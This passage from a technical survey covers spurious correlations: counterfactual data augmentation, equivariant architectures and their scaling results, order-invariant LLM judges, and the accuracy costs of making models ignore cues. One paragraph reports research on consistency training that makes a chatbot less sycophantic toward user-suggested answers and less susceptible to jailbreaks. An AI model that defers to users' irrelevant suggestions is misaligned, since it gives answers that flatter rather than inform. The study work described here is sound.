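|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
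| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but lowered it on the others. Broader edits that replaced whole phrases generalized better to other types. The harm also depended on how much of the training data was edited. When edited copies made up only 10% of 7,000 examples, training on insertions left accuracy on negations at 77.3%, the same as training without edits.

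Their second explanation is that editors have habits too, which can strengthen correlations already in the data. Hypotheses containing words like "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the edited data increased this imbalance. On ordinary MNLI pairs where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. This fits Huang and colleagues' poor result with negation.

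Models' neglect of unedited features may also help explain why editing worked better for film reviews than for sentence pairs. A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, so a worker has to change many of them to flip the label, whereas changing one word is often enough to flip the label of a sentence pair.

### Rewriting a named cue

Label-keeping edits start from the cue, so they don't teach the model to neglect core features. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, developed the theory for them using clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. Suppose we had every patient's note as each of K caregivers would have written it. Training on N patients would then minimise

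(1 / NK) Σ_i Σ_c ℓ(h(x_i(c)), y_i),

where h is the classifier and x_i(c) is patient i's note in caregiver c's style. Every diagnosis now appears equally often in every style. With perfect rewrites and unlimited data, the resulting classifier has the best possible worst-case accuracy over all associations between caregiver and diagnosis.

A simpler way to break the association is to give more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count about 15 times. The training set would still contain only 56 such birds, whereas edits could put all 1,113 waterbirds on land. Feder and colleagues show that reweighting can need much more data when cue and label are strongly associated. In their guarantee for augmentation, the possible error grows with the distance between the generated notes and the notes the caregivers would really have written.

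Imitating a caregiver's style carelessly can introduce false information about a patient. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a careless imitation would invent blood-pressure readings for everybody. The researchers therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results. They estimated the caregiver's effect from the change between a matched patient's earlier note and discharge summary, then added that change to the original patient's earlier note. In their main clinical experiments, they edited numerical representations of the notes, not their wording.

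On notes from other hospitals, training with edited examples raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, compared with standard training. It also outperformed reweighting and several other methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. It did not help on notes from the original hospital, where the caregiver's style was still informative.

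Sometimes only part of a cue is a nuisance. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) separates the features of a location that help prediction everywhere from those that help only in the training locations. In photographs from wildlife cameras, for example, the habitat is useful evidence about the species, but the particular patch of ground isn't. Pasting an animal only onto backgrounds from places where its species occurs varies the patch of ground while keeping the habitat.

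### Language models and image generators as editors

Language models have made edits much cheaper. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) returned to SNLI and first searched for word pairs that predicted a label. For example, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. A language model then edited the premise to change the label while the hypothesis stayed the same, so that each of these word pairs appeared equally often with two different labels. Two language models had to approve every edit.

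The main measure was *consistency*, the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both the original and the edited version right. Further training on the 14,631 pairs alone raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, freshly sampled on each pass through the data, gave the same consistency with 88.4% accuracy. The mixing result is useful, but the consistency gain was measured on a test set built with the same editing method and aimed at the same phrases, which is where edits should look best according to Joshi and He's results.

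Results with generated images are mostly encouraging. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) edited X-rays to look as if they had been taken from a different view. Training on these images made classifiers rely less on the view without making them worse at telling diseases apart. This held when the researchers tested the classifiers on images from a different generator, so the classifiers had not just adapted to the first generator's quirks.

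*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several corrections on nine datasets. CFKD, which generates counterfactual images to correct a trained classifier, had the highest average group accuracy on six. On one version of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, it had the lowest, no better than the uncorrected classifier. The study notes that nobody knows exactly what a counterfactual slide should look like or what its true label would be.

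*Consistency training* applies the label-keeping idea to chatbots. Developers add an irrelevant cue to a prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B", and train the model to respond as it did without the cue. Because the target is the model's own earlier response, nobody has to write a correct answer. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues, whether the training matched the model's outputs or its internal activity.

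However, a user's suggestion is sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small language models. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. An invariant model ignores the suggestion whether it is right or wrong, so this result is a failure only if the suggestion carries information worth using. Developers need to decide whether it does before they choose edits that leave the label unchanged.

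The same edits can help even when developers cannot retrain the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of each test input for every value of the cue and average the model's predictions across the versions. If a model gives a biography a 90% chance of describing a surgeon when the names and pronouns are male and 70% when they are female, both versions get 80%. The average does not depend on the cue if the edits change nothing else. Across six language models and two text benchmarks, their best procedure often performed nearly as well as training on balanced data, though it requires several predictions for each input.

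### Which edits work

In another experiment by Feder and colleagues, generated examples helped only when they targeted a specific cue. The researchers made restaurant ratings correlate with whether the review mentioned food, then changed that correlation in the test data. Standard training reached 64% accuracy. Adding examples that a language model generated with no particular cue in mind lowered accuracy to 62%. Having the model rewrite reviews with and without food mentions, guided by matched examples, raised it to 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting. On the original data, the targeted rewrites lowered accuracy only slightly, from 85% to 84%.

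Knowing which cue to remove is not enough if the edited examples are too uniform. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, every training cue came at the start of the prompt. When the same cue came at the end, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a subtler problem that arises when editors don't know the context of an example. Suppose a model should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor sees a cheerful review, assumes that the reviewer liked the product, and writes a negative version. But the reviewer may have been sarcastic, and might have written in a neutral tone if they had liked the product. If nobody adds that neutral version, the model can still treat it differently. They recommend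 giving editors all the likely contexts.

Variety helps with label-flipping edits too. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model rewrite film-review sentences more freely, keeping the subject matter but changing most of the wording. In most tests on other kinds of text, these looser edits worked better than the hand-made minimal ones.

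Howard and colleagues also show that automatic edits can easily produce wrong labels. One reviewer wrote that "unfortunately" they had to rent a console to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy it. An earlier program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" and labelled the result negative, though the review was still clearly positive.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much classifiers gain from better edits. Its classifiers identify the opinion about one aspect of a product or service, and its robustness score measures their performance on edited pairs.

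| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| With word-list edits | 86.8% | 64.1% |
| With edits from a simple language-model prompt | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| With constrained edits | 88.4% | 74.6% |

The word-list edits did little to improve robustness and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, which the paper attributes to noisy or unnatural examples. Checking every edit doesn't help with cues that the edits leave untouched. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) analyses both problems together.

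## Can the architecture make the cue irrelevant?

Training on edited examples can reduce a model's reliance on a cue, but the cue may still affect the model's output on new inputs. For a few cues, developers can choose an architecture whose output cannot depend on the cue, whatever the training data.

### Invariance and equivariance

These architectures rely on a *group* of transformations, a set in which any two transformations combine into another member of the set and every transformation can be undone. The four quarter turns of a square image (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°) form a group. Write gx for the input x after transformation g. A model f is *invariant* to the group if

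f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group,

and *equivariant* if

f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in the group.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a model that predicts its energy should be invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so a model that predicts the forces should be equivariant. Invariance to rotation is counterfactual invariance with orientation as the cue.

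Averaging over the group makes any model invariant:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx), where |G| is the number of transformations.

Suppose a network's score for "cat" is 0.9 for a photograph in its original orientation, then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 after successive quarter turns. The average is 0.5. If the photograph is first rotated by a quarter turn, the network gives the same four scores in a different order (0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9), so the average is still 0.5. Averaging over only 0° and 90° would give 0.55 for the original and 0.35 for the rotated copy, because those two turns do not form a group.

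Running the whole network on every copy takes a lot of computation, so many designs use equivariant layers, which preserve information about orientation, and pool over the group once at the end. Convolutional networks do this for position. Shifting an image shifts the network's internal features, and pooling over all positions discards their locations.

The group has to match the task. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points whose labels alternate around a circle like petals and gaps. Networks that averaged over turns of 0.7 times the angle at which the labels repeat did worse than networks with no averaging. With four petals, the labels repeat every 90°, so the mismatched turn is 63°, which moves a point from the centre of a petal into a gap, where the label is the opposite. The study is small and exploratory, but this was its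 most robust result.

### Which cues are transformations

Group averaging needs a program that can produce every version of any input. This is easy for position, rotation and order, because the program only moves pixels, atoms or answers around.

The hospital that took an X-ray is a different kind of cue, because nobody has a formula for turning one hospital's image into the image another would have produced. Such a formula might have to restore details that the first scanner never recorded. Writing style and tone pose similar problems. There are many ways to make a sentence friendlier, some of which change its meaning, and making it neutral again rarely recovers the original.

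Averaging predictions over rewritten versions of an input, as Matton and colleagues do, makes the result exactly invariant only if the rewriter produces the same set of versions whichever one it starts from.

### Building the symmetry in or learning it from data

The alternative is to train an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of the training data. This works with any architecture, but the network learns the symmetry only approximately. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models of atomic forces on how exactly they satisfy rotational symmetry. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, while models that had to learn it scored near 0. The test is strict, so a score near 0 does not imply large errors.

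Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume that it needs an example about every 0.1 ångström, a small fraction of an atom's width. For an atom 4 ångströms from the centre, covering every direction takes

4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 rotations,

which is feasible with a large dataset. Mirror images need only one extra copy. But a program can list 30 neighbouring atoms in 30! orders, or about 2.7 × 10³², so nearly all current models build in invariance to order, while several leave rotation to be learned.

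Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared the two approaches on simulated collisions between rigid objects. Each model received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted the positions at a third. One model was a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The other was a transformer with built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections. The researchers varied the training compute C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations and fitted the lowest loss at each budget:

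standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268  
equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every budget. In the fitted curves, the standard model's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to say that the advantage was shrinking.

These budgets measure arithmetic operations, not training time. Brehmer and colleagues note that two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and that their equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. According to their fit, the standard transformer would need about 13 times the compute to halve its loss, so a tenfold difference in speed would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage.

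They also fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. With little data, the equivariant model performed far better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. Giving each example a new random rotation, shift or reflection on every pass closed the gap, but only when training ran for thousands of passes. When the transformer saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference.

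### Scaling studies of molecules

Later results on molecules conflict on whether the advantage stays constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces. Loss fell in proportion to C^(−γ), and γ differed greatly between architectures.

| Architecture | Rotation symmetry | γ | Loss after tenfold compute |
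|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Not built in | 0.14 | 72% of previous |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.40 | 40% |

On these figures the gap widens as compute grows, and the trend also held when they measured compute in hours of processor time. In a separate test, they trained the plain network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Augmentation prevented overfitting but left the exponent at 0.14. Adding a loss on five rotated copies of each example did not improve the exponent either, and it increased the compute per training step sixfold.

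However, symmetry cannot explain the whole trend. The last three architectures all have exact rotation symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, while the exponents of EGNN and the architecture without symmetry differ by only 0.03. Much of the advantage probably comes from how richly each architecture describes geometry.

The results also depend on which unconstrained model is used. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble training standard transformers at scale and used a simpler network. Bigi and colleagues trained a transformer-based model without built-in rotation symmetry and matched the best equivariant models on a benchmark for discovering stable materials. On a molecular dataset with seven subsets, a smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes as eSEN, but each pass probably used less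 compute, so they estimate that the total compute was similar. They compared finished models and did not fit a scaling law, so eSEN could still improve faster with more compute.

The remaining asymmetry can change the result of a simulation. Bigi and colleagues used their model to simulate titanium, starting from an unstable but perfectly symmetric crystal. An exactly equivariant model would have left the crystal there because all the forces cancel, but their model's slight directional bias pushed the crystal into a different structure. They recommend averaging predictions over rotations, or enforcing the crystal's known symmetry, when this matters.

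Developers of large generative models of molecules have moved towards augmentation, as *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model that dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. *Zatom-1* (2026), however, reports that an equivariant version of its molecular transformer learned faster and reached better validation scores. Built-in symmetry clearly reduces the data a model needs, but the evidence is inconclusive on whether it still reduces compute compared with the best unconstrained designs.

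*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) built equivariance to quarter turns into a standard image network and tested it on nine datasets of ordinary photographs. Without pretraining, the equivariant network was on average 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, with a sixth of the parameters. The gain shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and after pretraining on ImageNet the equivariant network was 2.8 points less accurate than the standard network.

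Augmenting the training data with random quarter turns lowered the standard network's accuracy by 7.7 points. The network had to learn each object in four orientations, but the test photographs showed only the normal one.

### When orientation carries information

A network with equivariant layers can still use orientation. In Hölzl and colleagues' best network, the final classifier received four sets of features, one for each orientation, and could weight them differently. When the researchers pooled these features into an invariant summary, average accuracy fell by 5.0 points. The loss was largest on SUN397, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, where accuracy fell from 38.5% to 27.7%. The standard network scored 35.8%. Orientation is useful for scenes because they have floors at the bottom and skies at the top.

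*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem under the name *distributional symmetry breaking*, which means that an input x and its transformed version gx are not equally common in the data. For example, photographs usually show mugs upright, even though the correct label is invariant to rotation.

They prove that a fully equivariant network cannot learn from such a pattern. Let f_θ be a network with weights θ that is equivariant for every choice of θ. Let ℓ be a loss that stays the same when the prediction and the target rotate together. Now rotate each training example (x_i, y_i) by its own arbitrary g_i. The loss on that example is

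ℓ(f_θ(g_i x_i), g_i y_i) = ℓ(g_i f_θ(x_i), g_i y_i) = ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

The first step uses the network's equivariance and the second uses the property of the loss. Because the equation holds for every θ, the original and rotated datasets produce the same gradients. Gradient descent from the same starting weights therefore reaches the same network whether the dataset is carefully aligned or randomly rotated. The theorem does not cover Hölzl and colleagues' best network, because its final classifier can treat the orientations differently.

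Making a cue irrelevant can greatly reduce accuracy. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and most researchers use a version in which the objects are already aligned. An ordinary network trained without rotation scored 78.1% on aligned test objects and 16.9% on randomly rotated ones. Training on rotated objects gave about 62% on both, and an equivariant network scored 60.1%. Relying on orientation therefore raises the ordinary network's accuracy by about 16 points if future objects are aligned, but it is a shortcut that lowers accuracy by about 45 points if they are randomly rotated.

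Alignment alone is no reason to avoid a symmetric architecture. Lawrence and colleagues measure alignment by training a second classifier to tell original inputs from randomly rotated ones, where 50% accuracy means the data have no preferred orientation. The classifier reached 93.9% on ModelNet40 and 98.3% on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. Yet for nearly all properties in QM9, equivariance either helped or did no significant harm. On the related dataset QM7b, it reduced the error in predicting how charge is distributed across a molecule from 100 to 41 thousandths of an atomic unit.

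The difference seems to be whether orientation predicts the label. In QM9, the alignment probably comes from a software convention that has little to do with chemistry. Predicting the label from orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On three QM9 properties, random rotation raised the error by only 2–5%.

Averaging a finished model over rotations can also raise its error. A model trained on aligned data may divide its weight between an invariant feature and a correlated one that depends on orientation. Averaging then removes the orientation-dependent part without strengthening the invariant one. For linear regression with more examples than features, Lawrence and colleagues prove that training on all transformed copies lowers the expected error, even if the original data are aligned. Averaging only at test time can raise the error without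 limit. With more features than examples, even training on transformed copies can do harm when such correlations are strong.

### The order of two answers

When a language model compares two answers, their order is a nuisance cue like rotation, but with only two possible arrangements. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot depend on the order, because it computes r(A) from A alone and r(B) from B alone.

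A judge that reads both answers together is not guaranteed to give the same verdict when their order is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs to three language models in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama3-8B. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of order but doubles the number of runs. Averaging over every order of k answers takes k! runs, or 120 for five answers.

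Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, build order invariance into the language model instead. A transformer normally detects order from position numbers and from *attention*, the mechanism by which each word draws on others, usually only earlier ones. Set-LLM changes both:

1. Every option starts at the same position number, so none comes first. Words within an option keep their order.
2. Words in one option cannot attend to words in another.
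3. The words of the question and options no longer attend only to what precedes them, since that restriction would also reveal the order.

Set-LLM's output is provably the same for every order of the answer options. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% over all orders but answered only 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM, with the same training data, scored 65.0% on both measures. Across five models and four datasets, one run of Set-LLM beat a vote over many orders in 16 of 20 comparisons. Set-LLM needs fine-tuning. It was also evaluated at higher numerical precision, which slows it down, because rounding errors can otherwise depend on the order.

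*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes back to scoring each option separately. It requires that the order of the options make no difference and that the relative odds of any two options not depend on what else is on the list. The second condition means that the probabilities must come from a score for each option alone. Bradley-Terry reward models are the two-option case. Prism-1 reads each option in its own block after a shared question and scores them all in a single run.

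The table shows average results on five benchmarks. The first figure in each pair is for Gemma 4 12B and the second is for Qwen3-8B. All the methods used the same fine-tuning data.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by one shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Options read together, trained on shuffled orders | 80.4% / 77.9% | 7.1% / 7.4% |
| Same model, averaged over rotations of the list | 81.0% / 77.9% | 2.3% / 3.0% |
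| Set-LLM | 75.5% / 72.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5% / 78.0% | 0% / 0% |

Training on shuffled orders is the equivalent of augmentation with rotated images. It reduced the share of answers that changed with the order from 12–20% to about 7%, but the share was still about 6% after three passes. Averaging over rotations of the list leaves some order effects because k options have k! possible orders but only k rotations.

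Prism-1 lost 0.9 points on one model and nothing on the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Set-LLM's effect on performance is less certain. Egressy and Stühmer found little or no loss, even on datasets absent from training, but Teng and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code was not public.

Separate scoring works poorly for questions such as "which is the odd one out?", where the answer depends on the other options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which the instructions list the possible grades can influence a judge that grades one answer at a time. An answer's score can also still rise with its length or confident tone, because nothing in the architecture separates those from the answer's content.

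## When does ignoring a cue pay, and what does it cost?

Whether a model should ignore a cue depends on how the cue will behave after training. Suppose two labels are equally common. In training, a core feature matches the label 80% of the time and a nuisance cue matches it 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The table shows how often each combination occurs in training, and how often it would occur if the cue matched the label only 5% of the time.

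| Core feature | Cue | Cue agrees 95% of the time | Cue agrees 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 4% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 19% | 1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | 19% |

Following the cue instead of the core feature changes a prediction only when the two point to different labels. In training, the cue is right in 19 of every 23 such cases. Standard training therefore produces a model that always follows the cue and scores 95%, while an invariant model scores 80%.

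If the cue agrees with the label in a share q of cases at deployment, the cue-following model scores q and the invariant model still scores 80%. The invariant model is more accurate whenever q is below 80%, the reliability of the core feature. At q = 5%, for example, the scores are 5% and 80%. If the cue had agreed with the label 99% of the time in training, ignoring it would lower accuracy on similar data by 19 points instead of 15, but the break-even point would still be 80%.

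Deployment data may also mix the two conditions. If a share s of the examples comes from a place where the cue agrees only 5% of the time, the cue-following model's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.90s, which drops below 0.80 once s exceeds one sixth. The same calculation for the ModelNet40 networks that Lawrence and colleagues trained shows that the network that relies on orientation is more accurate overall if fewer than about 26% of future objects are randomly rotated.

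### Using the cue after it changes

A cue that agrees with the label 5% of the time is as informative as one that agrees 95% of the time, because a model could predict the opposite of what the cue indicates. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how a model can learn the cue's new meaning from unlabelled deployment data. In the two-signal example, the core feature and the cue point to the same label in a share a of cases, where

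a = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (a − 0.2) / 0.6.

If the two signals match in 23% of the unlabelled examples, q must be 5%. This works only if the core feature is as reliable as before and the signals are still independent given the label.

In the paper's own experiment, the core feature was right 75% of the time. The cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in another and 10% in the test set. Standard training scored 9.9% on the test set, an invariant method 74.9%, and the method that relearned the cue 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. On PACS, a collection of images in four visual styles, relearning added only 2 to 3 points. Relearning also can't be combined with normalisation that removes the cue completely, because it needs the cue in the input.

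### Whether the label causes the features

In the two-signal example, the label produces both signals. Veitch and colleagues call this structure *anti-causal*, because the model predicts a cause from its effects. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film (the label) and the film's genre (the cue) both shape the text of the review. In the *causal* structure, the features produce the label. For example, readers vote a product review helpful because of its text, and the cue is whether the text sounds positive.

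In both structures, the cue and the label can be correlated even if neither affects the other. *Confounding* means they have a common cause. For instance, people who review books may be more positive than other reviewers, and people who buy books may click "helpful" more often. *Selection* means the correlation comes from how examples enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will seem to predict a high rating.

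Let f(X) be the prediction, Y the label and Z the cue. Veitch and colleagues prove that every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the following conditions:

| Structure | Source of the correlation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Features cause label | Confounding only | f(X) independent of Z |
| Features cause label | Selection only, and purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

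If a model's prediction f(X) is independent of the cue Z, predictions have the same distribution for every value of the cue. Independence given the label Y requires this only among examples with the same label. A correlation between the cue and the label is *purely spurious* if, once the cue is known, the part of the input that the cue doesn't affect contains all the input's remaining information about the label.

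Developers can enforce either condition by adding a training penalty for differences between the distributions, but choosing the wrong condition can discard most of the useful information. In the two-signal example, the right condition is independence given the label, which the invariant model satisfies. That model violates plain independence because the cue and the label usually agree in training. It predicts label 1 for 77% of the examples where the cue indicates label 1, and for 23% of the others. A model that doesn't use the cue could equalise those rates only by ignoring the core feature too, which would leave it with 50% accuracy. The best model that uses both signals and satisfies plain independence is only 53.7% accurate on the training distribution, and it isn't invariant.

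Veitch and colleagues' experiments fit this analysis. In one anti-causal test, they made the words "the" and "a" carry an artificial cue in clothing reviews. The matching penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed with the cue to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and accuracy on ordinary data was then very low. In another anti-causal task, with sentiment as the cue, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. On MNLI, where negation words are the cue, the matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy. The mismatched penalty gave no improvement over standard training.

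### When the best invariant model stays the best

A developer chooses a model using training data, so it matters whether the same choice would be right after a shift. Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that change the confounding or selection but not the causal structure or how common each label is. They prove that the invariant model with the lowest expected error on the training distribution also has the lowest error of any invariant model after the shift if one of these holds:

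- The label causes the features.
- The features cause the label, and the correlation comes from selection alone and is purely spurious.
- The features cause the label, the correlation comes from confounding alone and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the features.

Without the last condition, a confounder could change how the features affect the label. The relationship would then differ between training and deployment, and a model could not learn the deployment relationship from the training data.

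The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. A model that uses the cue may still do better than an invariant one after a mild shift, as in the two-signal example when q stays above 80%. Veitch and colleagues also show that, under the conditions above, the best invariant model has the lowest worst-case error if the correlation is purely spurious and every value of the cue occurs with at least two labels. Feder and colleagues prove a related result for the anti-causal case. If the input contains recoverable label information that the cue doesn't affect, the best classifier based on that information has the same accuracy however the cue and the label are associated.

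Invariance can be a poor choice when the cue affects the features in a useful way. In the earlier example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a more detailed review. An invariant model ignores the extra detail, even if readers in every shop would find it helpful.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their causal structures are restrictive. The structures rule out any connection, such as a common cause, between the cue and the part of the input it doesn't affect. Suppose younger reviewers prefer horror films and also write shorter sentences. Genre doesn't cause the short sentences, but the penalty would still discourage the model from using sentence length, so the method would discard more information than necessary. Veitch and colleagues also say it is unclear how to apply the theory to more complicated tasks, such as question answering.

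### Lost accuracy and lost core information

Ignoring a cue can lower accuracy on data like the training set, discard core information along with the cue, and affect some groups more than others. Some symmetric architectures also need extra computation.

Separating the first two costs requires knowing exactly which part of the input is a nuisance. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) studied such a case in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will find a lower value of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the sampled points' values, not the size of the differences, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order leaves the algorithms' performance exactly the same.

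The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Input to the model | Original test functions | Stretched test functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 features that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All features, recalculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The methods in the lower two rows are both invariant to stretching, but they lose different amounts of information. Dropping 23 features lowers R² on the original functions by 0.40. Recalculating the features from ranks instead recovers 0.21 of this loss, so the dropped features also contained information that the algorithms use. The other 0.19 came at least partly from the shortcut. Some of it also reflects a shortage of data, because doubling the training set with new functions of the same types raised the rank-based model's R² to 0.74.

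Giving the model both the original and the rank-based features did not help. It still relied on the original ones, and its R² on stretched functions was at most 0.25. Adding stretched training examples raised this R² to 0.69 but lowered R² on the original functions by 0.06–0.11.

Tanaka and colleagues also tested two algorithms that do respond to the size of the values. For these algorithms, stretching the values changes the correct answer, so value size is not a nuisance cue. With rank-based features, adding stretched training examples lowered R² on the original functions from 0.63 to 0.33 and raised it on the stretched functions to only 0.12.

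### Why removing a redundant cue can hurt

One might expect removal to be harmless if the core features already determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that it can still lower accuracy when training data are scarce. In one of their examples, three core features determine both the target and the cue:

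y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with cue s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit it perfectly, and training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the cue, that model predicts 2z₁. With the cue, it predicts z₁ + s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, this prediction equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model therefore indirectly puts weight on z₂ and z₃, which were both 0 in training.

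| Test example | Correct value | Prediction without cue | Prediction with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The cue leads to the right guess about z₂ and the wrong one about z₃, so removing it harms groups that differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups that differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the correlation between cue and label whether removal will help, even if the data are perfectly balanced.

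They also trained small networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One version received an extra input that recorded whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
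| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered accuracy by one point on average, but the change ranged from a gain of 26 points to a loss of 11. This comparison tests removing only the recorded attribute, since the photographs still showed any earrings. When the researchers removed an input for hair colour while keeping the earrings input, the model relied more on the earrings input, and accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings only.

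In a test of toxic comment classification, removing identity terms lowered accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised accuracy on non-toxic comments containing the word by 19 points. Part of the loss was unavoidable because some comments are insulting only with a particular identity term. Biased labels also contributed to the loss.

More training data can reduce the accuracy lost by ignoring a cue. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that input on the result. The new model's average accuracy was 83.2%, nearly as high as with the input, and it kept almost all of the gain for people with earrings only.

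### Which classes lose from augmentation

Data augmentation can also raise average accuracy while harming particular classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which teaches a network to recognise an object from part of a picture. On ImageNet, allowing crops as small as 8% of the picture raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. They argue that some classes can be recognised from a small crop, while others become hard to recognise when about half of the picture is missing. The network then trains on pictures that no longer show the labelled object.

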